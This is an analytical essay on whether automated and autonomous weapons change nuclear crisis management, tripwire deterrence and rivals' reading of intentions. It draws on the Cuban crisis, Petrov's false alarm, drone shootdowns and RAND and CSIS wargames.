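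Kennedy did announce a rule on October 22: the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack, "requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". Schelling points out that this contradicted the policy of controlled response McNamara had set out less than six months earlier. He thought a government would be readier to carry out the threat on impulse than after reflection. A machine that applied the president's words literally would have answered a single missile with an all-out nuclear attack, even if a Soviet officer in Cuba had fired it without orders.

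Soviet officers in Cuba did act without Moscow's approval that week, though with a conventional weapon. On October 27 they shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Four days earlier, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if a U-2 was shot down, the air force would attack the missile site responsible. Kennedy held the attack back. A system following the plan would have bombed the site and killed its Soviet crew. This would not necessarily have led to nuclear war, but Khrushchev would have had dead soldiers to avenge just as he was deciding whether to withdraw. On the Soviet side, though, strict obedience would have been safer, because a battery that could fire only on an order from Moscow would not have killed Anderson.

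That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The United States was publicly promising not to invade Cuba if the missiles left. Kennedy added in private that American missiles in Turkey would also go, within four or five months, as long as Moscow kept this secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next day. He could tell his supporters that he had saved Cuba from invasion, and President Kennedy could tell American voters and NATO allies that he hadn't traded away Turkey's defences. When Dobrynin tried to record the arrangement in a letter, Robert Kennedy gave the letter back, so the Soviet government had only his word.

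No American plan provided for this exchange. An automated negotiator could have offered it only if somebody had already thought of it and been willing to record it in the program. The episode is good evidence that people were needed to give reassurance and agree on an ending, because the deal depended on discretion and on each leader understanding the other's political difficulties.

The submarine B-59 is a harder case. On the same day, American crews near Cuba were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to notes from an anniversary conference, reproduced in Daily Kos (2003), the submarine crew's orders allowed them to use the torpedo if an attack made a hole in the hull. The notes also quote Vadim Orlov, the radio-intelligence officer aboard, who said the charges felt like "sledgehammers on a metal barrel".

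The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, has collected accounts of what followed. When B-59 surfaced that night to recharge its batteries, American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above it, shone searchlights on it and fired cannon around it. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, said that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

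How close the crew came to firing is disputed. Ketov was not on B-59, and neither Orlov nor two other crew members who later gave similar accounts saw the exchange on the tower. Orlov also described an order to assemble the nuclear torpedo, which the Archive calls controversial. In his only known public account, from 1997, Arkhipov said that the captain "could have" ordered a dive and then mistaken the gunfire for an attack. He left out his own role and mentioned nuclear weapons only in quoting a newspaper headline. The report the commanders drafted in December 1962 contains nothing about the incident. When the story reached an international audience in 2002, Thomas Blanton, then the Archive's director, gave reporters a simpler version, "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", which appears in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

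If the notes describe the orders correctly, a machine following them would not have fired, because the hull was intact. A machine with permission to fire once war began might have fired if its software had classified the cannon fire as an attack, as Savitsky did. Arkhipov's ability to read an ambiguous signal seems to have mattered because Savitsky had misread the same signal. A blocked stairway also helped prevent the firing.

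### Serpukhov-15, September 1983

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, since Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month.

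Petrov's instructions were to pass such a warning up the chain of command, but he doubted it. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles when the other side could reply with hundreds. The satellite system was also new, and he didn't fully trust it. He reported a false alarm and waited to see whether ground radar would confirm the warning, which it never did. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

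Invented numbers can show how much Petrov's reasoning contributed. Suppose the chance of a real American attack on a given night was one in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm was one in 1,000. An alarm is then 100 times more likely to be false than real. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while a false alarm might easily show that number, the odds against a real attack rise to about 10,000 to one. Petrov used a fact about how governments behave that the warning system did not take into account.

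A computer can also do this calculation once somebody has supplied the inputs. Petrov's case is therefore evidence that a person can recognize a situation the designers did not expect. It is weaker evidence that only a person could reach the right answer. Engineers could have programmed the system to treat a five-missile attack as suspect, although they would also have had to anticipate the next anomaly.

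A system following Petrov's instructions would have reported an attack but not launched anything, because the decision to launch belonged to the Soviet leadership. By General Korobushin's figures for Soviet warning times, radar could have shown about 16 minutes after the satellite alarm that no missiles were coming. Nobody knows whether the leaders would have waited for the radar, though writers who credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war assume they would not have.

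### People as the source of the danger

These stories are also evidence against relying on people. Khrushchev caused the Cuban crisis by misjudging how Washington would react to the missiles. Soviet officers killed Anderson on their own initiative, and Savitsky panicked. The National Security Archive (2012) lists extreme heat, equipment breakdowns and the "reckless deployment" of nuclear torpedoes among the factors that made the crisis more dangerous. People had decided to send those torpedoes, in submarines ill-suited to tropical water. McNamara, who took part in the White House discussions throughout, came to doubt that anyone can manage a crisis, according to the CWIHP Bulletin (2024).

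The traits that Payne values can also do harm. Pride can give a government the will to resist, or make it take revenge after it has nothing left to gain. Payne accepts that human biases became a grave threat once people had nuclear weapons, but he sees no guarantee that AI would be safer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that very advanced AI might reduce misperception and emotional distortion. They add that a less capable system could overlook things that people grasp intuitively.

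Survivorship bias also affects the stories of officers who held back in nuclear crises. Suppose that ten officers in ten crises each have a 90 per cent chance of holding back, and that any one of them can start a nuclear war. The chance that all ten hold back is only 35 per cent. But historians would survive to write about the crises mainly if all ten did, and they would then find ten wise officers out of ten. They would find the same if each officer had only a 50 per cent chance of holding back. The absence of nuclear war is therefore weaker evidence about human judgment than it seems. Historians do survive conventional wars, so they can also record the cases where judgment failed. In July 1914 Europe's leaders knew one another, some of them were cousins, and they exchanged telegrams until the last days of peace, but they still went to war.

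Defenders of the human role reply that the other side knows human error from experience and can talk about it. On the day Anderson died, another American U-2 got lost on a flight near the North Pole and strayed over Soviet territory, where it could easily have looked like the last reconnaissance before an attack. Kennedy remarked that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. Because he knew that his own forces could blunder, he had reason to suspect that the missile crew in Cuba had blundered too. Khrushchev complained about the lost aircraft in his letter of October 28, in which he also agreed to remove the missiles. Each leader could treat the other's accident as an accident because both commanded large organisations of fallible people.

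A faulty algorithm gives an opponent less to go on than an officer's mistake does. The opponent may be unable to tell whether a strange move is a bug, a hacker's work or a deliberate order, and the government that owns the machine may not know either. That difference could shrink as armed forces gain experience of one another's machines. Talking also takes time. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct line in 1963. Leaders can explain a machine's mistake over such a line just as well as an officer's, if the other side's machines have not already responded.

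## Whether a threat deters when no soldier's life is at risk

President Kennedy did not retaliate for the death of the U-2 pilot shot down over Cuba, but nobody in Moscow could have been sure of that beforehand. Tripwire forces rely on the same doubt, because an invader would have to kill these soldiers and can't be sure that their country would then stay out of the war. If that is why troops deter, a state that replaces them with machines makes its threat less credible, because few voters would demand a war over a wrecked drone. Other scholars think that attackers mostly fear a defender who can fight well and keep fighting. In that case machines could make the threat more credible, because the defender can lose them and fight on.

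### Soldiers as a tripwire

The best-known tripwire force was the Western garrison in West Berlin, which was surrounded by communist East Germany. In 1966 Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops could do there against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he answered. Their deaths would leave Washington no graceful way to stay out of the war. In Fearon's terms, the garrison tied the president's hands, because voters and allies would punish him more for failing to respond to American deaths than for breaking a treaty.

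In *The Truth About Tripwires*, the political scientists Reiter and Poast (2021) argue that small tripwire forces deter very little. One of their reasons is that soldiers' deaths may not create an irresistible demand for war. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew, without a public backlash. After German submarines attacked two American destroyers in October 1941, killing 126 people, President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent.

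Even an attacker who expects the deaths to matter may think it can win too quickly for them to make a difference. In what strategists call a fait accompli, the attacker seizes the territory and digs in before reinforcements arrive, so the defender must either accept the loss or fight a long war to reverse it. *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough* (Poast and Reiter, 2021) notes that Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990 all expected a democracy to accept the loss. They were wrong, but deterrence had already failed when they attacked.

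Korea comes close to a controlled comparison. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By the spring of 1950 only a few hundred Americans remained. Stalin then agreed, on condition that the war be quick, so that the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses". When Stalin heard that the North Koreans had shot down American bombers, he urged Kim to go faster.

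Between the two decisions, the Soviet Union also tested its first atomic bomb and the Communists won the civil war in China. Reiter and Poast accept that the American withdrawal alone doesn't explain the invasion. But Stalin's questions are unusually direct evidence of what worried an attacker, and he asked what the troops could do in battle.

The evidence from Berlin is harder to interpret. Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin, even as a contingency, so Reiter and Poast conclude that the garrison had no attack to deter. A defender of Schelling could reply that an effective deterrent would also leave no plans in the archives, because nobody plans an attack that would obviously start a world war. Reiter (2025) adds in *Tripwire Force Deployments* that during the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American leaders tried to make troop deaths less likely because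 they feared such deaths would drag them into a war they didn't want. This is good evidence that governments dislike losing the choice of whether to fight. It also suggests that those leaders thought a few deaths might force them into war, which is Schelling's point.

Surveys of the public give Schelling limited support. In an experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz, Americans disapproved of a president who threatened an invader and then backed down, and they disapproved more strongly if 20 Americans had died in the first fighting. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the tripwire idea more directly, with stories about troops stationed abroad, and found effects that were small, limited to some scenarios, or absent. In *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?*, Ward and Musgrave report that support for intervention depended mostly on how respondents expected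 the battle to go and what it would cost. They allow that deaths might still matter by making it easier to get authorization from Congress. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues instead that nationalism makes even a small force a binding commitment.

### What a garrison of machines would change

Under the earlier inequality, a rival attacks if pB > C + qL, and a garrison can help deter it in two ways. Soldiers who could be killed but couldn't affect the fighting raise q, the chance that their country carries out its threat. A force that can fight lowers p, the chance that the attack succeeds, and raises C, the rival's losses in the attack. In the table, an island is worth 100 to the rival (B), and the rival would lose 300 in a war with the defender's full forces (L). All the figures are invented.

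| Garrison | p | C | q | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10 | 20% | 20 |
| 300 soldiers, if Schelling is right | 90% | 10 | 30% | −10 |
| 300 soldiers, if Reiter and Poast are right | 90% | 10 | 22% | 14 |
| A few patrol robots | 90% | 10 | 20% | 20 |
| Machines able to contest the landing | 50% | 30 | 10% | −10 |

A few patrol robots deter the rival no more than an empty beach would, because they can't stop the invasion and nobody would grieve their loss. Machines that can sink landing craft do deter the rival, even though the chance that the defender's main forces will come (q) is halved in the table. With these machines in place, q would have to fall below about 7 per cent before the rival would gain by attacking.

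There is some reason for the table's assumption that q falls when machines replace people. A state that keeps its soldiers at home may look as if it can't bear to lose them. Poast and Reiter quote a Chinese admiral who said in 2018 that the United States most feared "taking casualties". A rival who already believes this could take a garrison of drones as confirmation. How far q would fall is a guess, because no experiment has compared a human garrison with a robotic one of equal strength.

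Reiter and Poast's argument supports using machines as long as they delay the attacker. In a 2016 RAND wargame, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn, the capitals of Latvia and Estonia, in about 60 hours. Drones and mines that extended this to three weeks would prevent a fait accompli even if no NATO soldier died. By the same reasoning, Admiral Paparo's plan to delay an invasion of Taiwan with unmanned craft should deter China better than a few hundred marines on the island would.

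### Threats that are cheap to keep up

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, goes further and questions whether a threat must involve sacrifice to be believed. *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (Zegart 2014) considers the sacrifice of lives, money and political will. Sending ground troops means losing some of all three. That may show that a government is willing to start a war, but it also gives the government reasons to stop. An opponent knows that a government using drones can continue for years.

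Suppose a bombing campaign has to last two years to succeed. If a government that risks its pilots has a 5 per cent chance of losing political support in any given month, the campaign has a 29 per cent chance of lasting long enough. If drones cut the monthly risk to 1 per cent, the campaign's chance rises to 79 per cent. The advantage is much smaller in a short war. If the campaign has to last only one month, the chances are 95 per cent with pilots and 99 per cent with drones.

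Between 2015 and 2017, Zegart surveyed 259 experienced foreign officers studying at two American military colleges, the National Defense University and the Naval War College. Their answers suggested that costly signals are less credible than theorists assume, and that drones can show resolve in new ways. According to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, Zegart concluded that in long, indecisive wars resolve is "more about sustaining than initiating action".

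The survey is valuable because most research on signalling asks students or the general public. But it records what officers think would persuade them, and a leader under threat may react differently. The officers also came from countries on good enough terms with Washington to send them there, so few can have represented the states the United States most wants to deter. Zegart also limited her claim to a state with advanced armed drones facing one without any. That situation is now less common, and the war in Ukraine, where both sides have drones, remains a stalemate.

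Zegart's argument conflicts with Fearon's less than it seems to. By Fearon's test, sending a drone doesn't prove a state's resolve, because a bluffing state could send one too. Zegart argues that a state needs less resolve to carry out a threat when doing so risks little, so it has less to prove. This argument holds if drones alone can do enough harm to change the opponent's mind. If the threat would eventually require an army, the opponent still has to judge whether the state would send one.

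The ability to keep fighting without casualties could also help where a tripwire is weakest, against a fait accompli. An attacker who tries to seize territory this way is betting that the defender won't accept the deaths needed to take it back. That bet is worse if the defender can keep sinking supply ships for years without losing a sailor.

### Lost drones and lost crews

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and an officer in the US Air Force Reserve, ran wargames in the autumn of 2017 to test what happens after an attack on a machine. The 28 players, all with military experience, were split into seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to the same crisis. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia, which has a border dispute with an American ally, has used a missile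 to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace, and the wreckage has fallen on Katunia's side of the border.

Lin-Greenberg varied one thing, assigning teams at random. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a propeller plane, and that its crew of four had died. The results appear in Lin-Greenberg (2022), *Wargame of Drones*:

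- None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike. They proposed diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts, a show of force, or flying further from the border.
- All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended strikes on Katunian forces or bases. Two would also have sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Players also talked differently about losing a drone than about losing a crew. An officer on a drone team joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" and later concluded that they were "not going to war over a Predator". A colonel on a team that had lost a crew announced that the gloves were off. Still, several players on the drone teams worried that Katunia would take advantage if the United States did nothing, and one of those teams threatened force if it lost another drone.

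Seven teams is a very small sample, and Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical proof. Still, if three of the seven would have launched a strike no matter which aircraft they lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put all three in the crewed group. A more serious problem is that the comparison cannot separate the effect of having people aboard the MC-12 from the effect of their deaths. The aircraft also differed in price, at $17 million for the MC-12 and about $4 million for the Predator, but the teams that lost the MC-12 talked about the crew and never about money.

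To check the result, Lin-Greenberg gave a similar story to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. Some read about a drone, and others about a crewed aircraft whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. Those who read about the crewed aircraft chose stronger responses on average, even when the pilot had been rescued. Officers seem to treat an attack on people as a different kind of act from an attack on a drone, whether or not anyone dies.

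The effect may be weaker outside the United States. *Weird Birds* (Schulman 2018) summarizes a survey experiment by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. American experts and members of the public were more likely to escalate over a crewed aircraft than over a drone, but Indian respondents distinguished much less between the two. An American planner who assumes that every rival will treat the loss of a drone as minor may therefore be mistaken.

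Two incidents in 2015 resemble the wargame. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed over the border from Syria, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The countries, leaders and border were the same, but the jet was worth far more than the drone and was the second loss in two months. Russia had also been bombing rebels in Syria since September, so its retaliation was partly a continuation of that campaign.

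In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone that cost $130 million, more than many crewed fighters. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. "We had nobody in the drone," President Trump said, adding that it would have made "a big, big difference". This is the best evidence that lost lives matter more than the price of lost equipment in a decision to retaliate, because the decision-maker gave the reason himself. But Trump's account of what he would otherwise have done is a guess, and deaths do not always lead to retaliation. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States sent a large naval force but never struck back.

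### A cheaper target

The restraint that calms a crisis also makes attacking less risky. If Katunia knows that destroying a Predator will bring only a diplomatic note, it has less reason to hold back. Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected little retaliation. A patrol drone may therefore be worse than a soldier at keeping intruders out, even if it is better at spotting them.

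Some states already show less restraint toward drones than toward crewed aircraft. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, then struck and destroyed it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) notes that this would have broken a US-Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had carried a crew.

States with drones also take more risks. In a February 2026 talk, which Vercesi (2026) reports in *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg called this the "moral hazard effect" and expected confrontations to become more frequent but usually less intense. Whether the world becomes safer depends on how often incidents happen and how likely each one is to start a war. If an incident with a drone is a tenth as likely to start a war as one with a crewed aircraft, the gain disappears once incidents become ten times as common. Lin-Greenberg also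 expects states to show less restraint after repeated losses, and to do so sooner if they have few drones to spare.

Incidents are now frequent on NATO's eastern border. In September 2025 three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace. NATO jets intercepted them without firing, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) contrasts this with the Russian drones that fly into NATO territory, which the alliance's members usually try to shoot down. In June 2026 a French jet shot one down over Latvia (Sytas and Laizans, 2026, *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*). In November, jets over Lithuania at first held fire on another because it was above a built-up area near Kaunas, then tried twice to destroy it and failed (Daily Baltic, 2026, *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania*). Two weeks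 later Poland's military gave clearance to shoot down a Russian drone but let it go when it turned east (Vivdych, 2026, *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones*).

These incidents fit Lin-Greenberg's theory, but they are a poor test of it. NATO has another reason to shoot at drones, because a drone on a programmed route can't turn round when it meets an interceptor, as a pilot can. It is also unclear who owned some of the drones, and Russia has no reason to retaliate for the loss of one it didn't send. A Lithuanian military official thought that the November drone might have gone astray during a Ukrainian attack on Russia, and Latvia could not identify one that crossed its border on November 27 (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

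China uses drones near Taiwan where a crewed flight would put a pilot at risk. Japan's Joint Staff reported that on December 3, 2026, a Chinese TB-001 drone, a type that can carry weapons, flew between Taiwan and the Japanese island of Yonaguni into the Pacific and returned by the same route. Japan sent up fighters to meet it, and their pilots were the only people in danger. A state can repeat such flights for as long as it likes, while its neighbour wears out aircraft and crews intercepting them.

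### Whether bloodless wars are easier to start

The objection to autonomous weapons that Heller found most persuasive is that states will start wars more readily when fewer people die in them. This extends the same moral hazard to whole wars. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023, examines this with a game-theoretic model in which two major powers confront each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving an attacker's prospects of success (raising p in the earlier sum), reducing the economic cost of the war (lowering C) and increasing the political benefits of fighting (raising B).

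The dissertation describes these effects as marginal and not guaranteed, but a marginal change can matter when a rival is close to attacking. In the example of the island defended by capable machines, an attack was worth minus 10 to the rival. If the rival's own machines raise its chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent, cut its costs from 30 to 25 and raise the value of the island from 100 to 105, an attack is worth almost 3, and deterrence fails. If the attack had originally been worth minus 50, the same changes would not lead the rival to attack.

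Reducing the losses from war also helps defenders. A government that can rescue an ally without losing many people is more likely to do it, which raises q. The dissertation advises the United States to invest in technology that improves its chance of winning and makes mobilization cheaper, because both make its commitments more believable. It gives less support to technology that only reduces the losses from fighting. Whether robots cause more wars overall therefore depends on whether they change attackers' or defenders' calculations more, and a model can't determine that without real figures.

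The dissertation also tested the most familiar form of the argument, that the public will support a war if machines do the fighting. In a survey of Russians, robotic technology had no significant effect on support for a military intervention. Moral arguments had the largest effect on opinion. This counts against the view that only fear of casualties restrains the public. But the survey used one scenario, people in an authoritarian state may answer questions about war carefully, and a Russian president depends less on public consent than an American one does.

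American opinion seems more responsive to the choice of weapon. In the think tank's experiment, respondents in both countries were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft into a contested area. Schulman also cites Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia MacDonald, who found that Americans preferred unmanned strikes to manned ones, but that this preference did not necessarily make them more supportive of using force overall.

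Officials may matter more than voters. Schulman, who worked on the National Security Council staff under President Obama, recalls that civilians there would never have proposed moving a particular fighter jet but routinely suggested drones. Drones gave them an option where they had previously had none, or none as simple. Her account supports the claim that machines make small uses of force easier to start, but it is much weaker evidence about invasions, which still require people to hold the ground.

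### Evidence that would settle it

Lin-Greenberg's players were defenders deciding how to respond. To find out what deters, researchers would have to put players in the attacker's place. Teams of officers and civilian officials, preferably from several countries, could plan the seizure of an island and decide whether to go ahead. The organisers would randomly vary whether the garrison consists of soldiers or machines, and whether it is a token force or strong enough to delay the landing. If Schelling is right, token soldiers should stop more attacks than token machines. If Reiter and Poast are right, strength should matter a great deal and the presence of soldiers very little. Also varying whether the defender can sustain a long war of reconquest would test Zegart's argument.

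To study real incidents, researchers need to count drone flights as well as shootdowns. A list of drones destroyed without retaliation can show that each incident stayed small, but not whether states take more risks because no crew is aboard. Researchers would also need to exclude stray drones whose owners are unknown.

A state that replaced a human garrison with an equally strong robotic one, while its rival and its alliances stayed the same, would provide a natural experiment. South Korea, with its shrinking army and automated guns along the border, may come closest. Even there, a quiet border could mean that the machines deterred an attack or that nobody had planned one. Historians could tell which only from the rival's records, and they waited about four decades to read what Stalin had asked Kim about the Americans.

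## Whether rivals can read each other's intentions through automated forces

When American troops left South Korea in 1949, Stalin could be sure that somebody in Washington had decided to withdraw them. A rival watching an automated force can't be as sure that anyone decided on what it does. If an unmanned patrol boat turns toward a frigate and switches on its targeting radar, the frigate's captain can't tell whether a leader ordered this, a setting an officer chose weeks ago happened to cause it, there was a software error, or a hacker took over, although each would call for a different response.

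An example with invented numbers shows how much information the captain loses. Before the approach, the captain thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the boat's owner wants a fight. A government that wants a fight would order such an approach half the time, and a peaceful government 1 per cent of the time. If such approaches happened only on a government's orders, seeing one should raise the captain's estimate to 85 per cent. But if settings, faults and hacks also cause them 20 per cent of the time, whatever the government wants, the estimate should rise only to 24 per cent. The captain is then less likely to start a war over a software fault, but more likely to miss a real threat. The owner can also exploit the doubt by ordering a probe and calling it a malfunction.

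Johnson (2023) notes in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that leaders tend to think an adversary is more centralised and disciplined than it is. A captain with this bias may think a rival's malfunctioning machine is following orders.

### One encounter, read four ways

RAND argued in 2020 that when machines make decisions, people still have to understand each other, but they also have to understand machines, and machines have to understand people and other machines.

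Take a naval blockade, a setting that Sacks also uses. A line of armed patrol boats guards a strait, with orders to attack any foreign warship that comes within five kilometres. A rival frigate approaches and stops six kilometres away because its captain wants to show resolve without starting a fight.

If the boats have crews, their commander can wonder why the frigate stopped. A captain who meant to attack would probably have kept going, so the commander holds fire and tries the radio. People often get such judgments wrong. In a 2014 US Department of Defense simulation, the Chinese side moved long-range missiles out of their bases to keep them safe, and the American side took this as a show of resolve. The Chinese side later sent missile submarines into the Bohai Sea, this time to show resolve, but the American side never learned of it.

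If the boats are unmanned, the frigate's captain has to judge the other side's intentions from how the machines behave. The captain may not know whether the limit is really five kilometres, or whether anyone ashore can override the boats. If one boat moves 300 metres closer, the movement could be a threat, an error or the effect of the tide.

The boats' software also has to interpret the captain's behaviour from distance, speed and radar emissions. If it uses only a distance rule, it will treat a frigate at six kilometres as harmless, even if the frigate is about to fire missiles. If it predicts where ships are heading, it may classify the frigate as an attacker a minute before the frigate stops, and neither method accounts for the captain's reason for stopping.

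The frigate could instead be an unmanned ship programmed to advance until it meets resistance and then withdraw a kilometre. The two sides' programs would then react to each other's movements, and officers on both sides may learn what happened from a log. This could work well if the governments had agreed on rules, just as collision regulations let strangers pass safely at sea. Without such rules, the boats' software could easily misclassify a test of the boundary as the start of an attack.

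Sacks sorts blockades of this kind by whether the weapons reliably do what their owner intends and whether the rival understands those intentions.

| | The rival has understood | The rival has not understood |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons are reliable | Both sides know where the line is and what happens there | The rival may cross the line because it doubts the threat |
| The weapons are unreliable | The rival stays away because of a reliability that doesn't exist | Neither side knows what will happen |

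Sacks considers reliable weapons and a well-informed rival the most stable combination. Sacks also suggests that a state could show determination by openly switching its weapons to autonomous mode, because the rival would then know that crossing the line will trigger them. But a patrol boat looks the same in either mode, so the rival may have no evidence of the switch except the defender's statement.

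### RAND's wargame

Players in RAND's wargame used autonomy settings as a signal in this way. The game imagined a future East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all have large numbers of autonomous systems. Junichi Fukuda gave a move-by-move account in 2020 for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank:

1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. This had little effect, because the carrier was not very modern.
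2. Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched.
3. On its AI system's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side was bewildered and saw no point in the move. The blockade failed.
4. China then used submarines and drones to stop Japanese merchant ships from leaving port, and sank an unmanned cargo ship.
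5. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft. They responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the fleets around the islands. The fleets suffered casualties and withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said that it would next have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

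It is hard to tell whether the autonomy setting worked as a signal. China did not interfere with the exercise but then pressured Japan elsewhere, and it might have done the same if crews had kept control of the missile defences.

The lone destroyer is a clearer case of misreading. When a human planner does something odd, the other side can at least guess why. But Fukuda points out that even the people who carry out an AI system's plan may not understand the reasons for it.

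RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Fukuda's account gives more weight to other causes. China's side may have thought it was running little risk because it was attacking only unmanned ships and aircraft. Its opponents didn't know its AI system's objective and eventually decided that they had tolerated enough, so the decision to sink the submarine seems deliberate.

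RAND also compared combinations of people and machines. It judged escalation least likely when people decide and machines do the fighting, which was roughly how Japan and the United States operated. Keeping people in charge made those two countries less dangerous but more passive. RAND thought escalation extremely likely when machines decide and people are aboard the ships, as on the Chinese side. But the Chinese side also chose when to escalate and ended the game claiming victory.

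One game can't establish any of this. RAND called its study exploratory, and nobody played the same crisis with crewed ships and human planners to see whether it would have gone better. Different players might also have ignored the advice to send a single destroyer.

### An experiment with 29 officials

CSIS came closer to a controlled test in two games from early 2023, described in *Algorithmic Stability*, with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. All of them acted for an invented country, Green, whose ally Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple, a nuclear-armed rival. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated whatever the players did. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that one group learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the other knew that Purple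 had AI but not how it used it.

In the first round, each player picked three responses to a crisis from a list of 24, ranging from diplomacy to military moves. In the second, Purple's missiles hit bases in Orange and killed about 20 of Orange's troops and four of Green's advisers. In the third, Purple attacked targets across the region, including Green's early warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

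Most choices didn't differ significantly between the groups. Both groups combined diplomacy with pressure, and on average they chose equally severe responses. They attacked similar parts of Purple's military network and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear war. Players in both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple but worried that Purple's software might mistake the extra aircraft for preparations to attack.

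The two groups differed most clearly in the third round. Players who didn't know how Purple used AI chose stronger conventional attacks, while those who knew preferred limited strikes and talked about sending a message to both Purple's leaders and their algorithms. A hint of this appeared in the first round, when the uninformed group chose medium-strength responses 23 times and the mildest responses 4 times, compared with 14 and 10 for the informed group. CSIS thinks the uninformed players were probing, and warns that a state could escalate by accident while testing a rival to learn how its machines work.

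The warning is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. CSIS compared the groups in about six ways and found one significant difference. If each comparison had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, six comparisons would produce at least one about a quarter of the time. The players also discussed the crisis in their groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced several choices. The many comparisons that showed no difference are also weak evidence, because a sample of 29 would reveal only large effects.

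The CSIS games tested the effect of not knowing about a rival's AI rather than the effect of the AI itself, because both groups faced a rival that had it. Purple also followed a script, so it could not misread Green's restraint or respond to it. CSIS nevertheless presents its results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

### Escalation at machine speed

People who worry about "flash wars" often compare them to the U.S. stock market crash of May 6, 2010. An investment firm's program was selling about $4 billion of futures contracts at a pace that depended on the volume of trading, not the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth within seconds. This raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading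 in the main contract for five seconds, and prices soon recovered.

Rival armed forces could create a similar loop. Suppose each side's software responds to a hostile act with one 20 per cent stronger, which its designers regard as restrained. The tenth response would be about six times as strong as the original act. Senior officers would have five hours to notice the pattern and stop it if crews took half an hour over each response, but only 50 seconds if software took five seconds.

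Stock exchanges can halt every trading program at once, and American exchanges cancelled many of the strangest trades made during the flash crash. A flash war would be worse in this respect, because no one has the authority to halt both navies in a battle and a sinking can't be reversed. But ships move much more slowly than share prices and run out of missiles, so people usually have more time to intervene. The comparison therefore fits cyberattacks and missile defence better than a campaign at sea.

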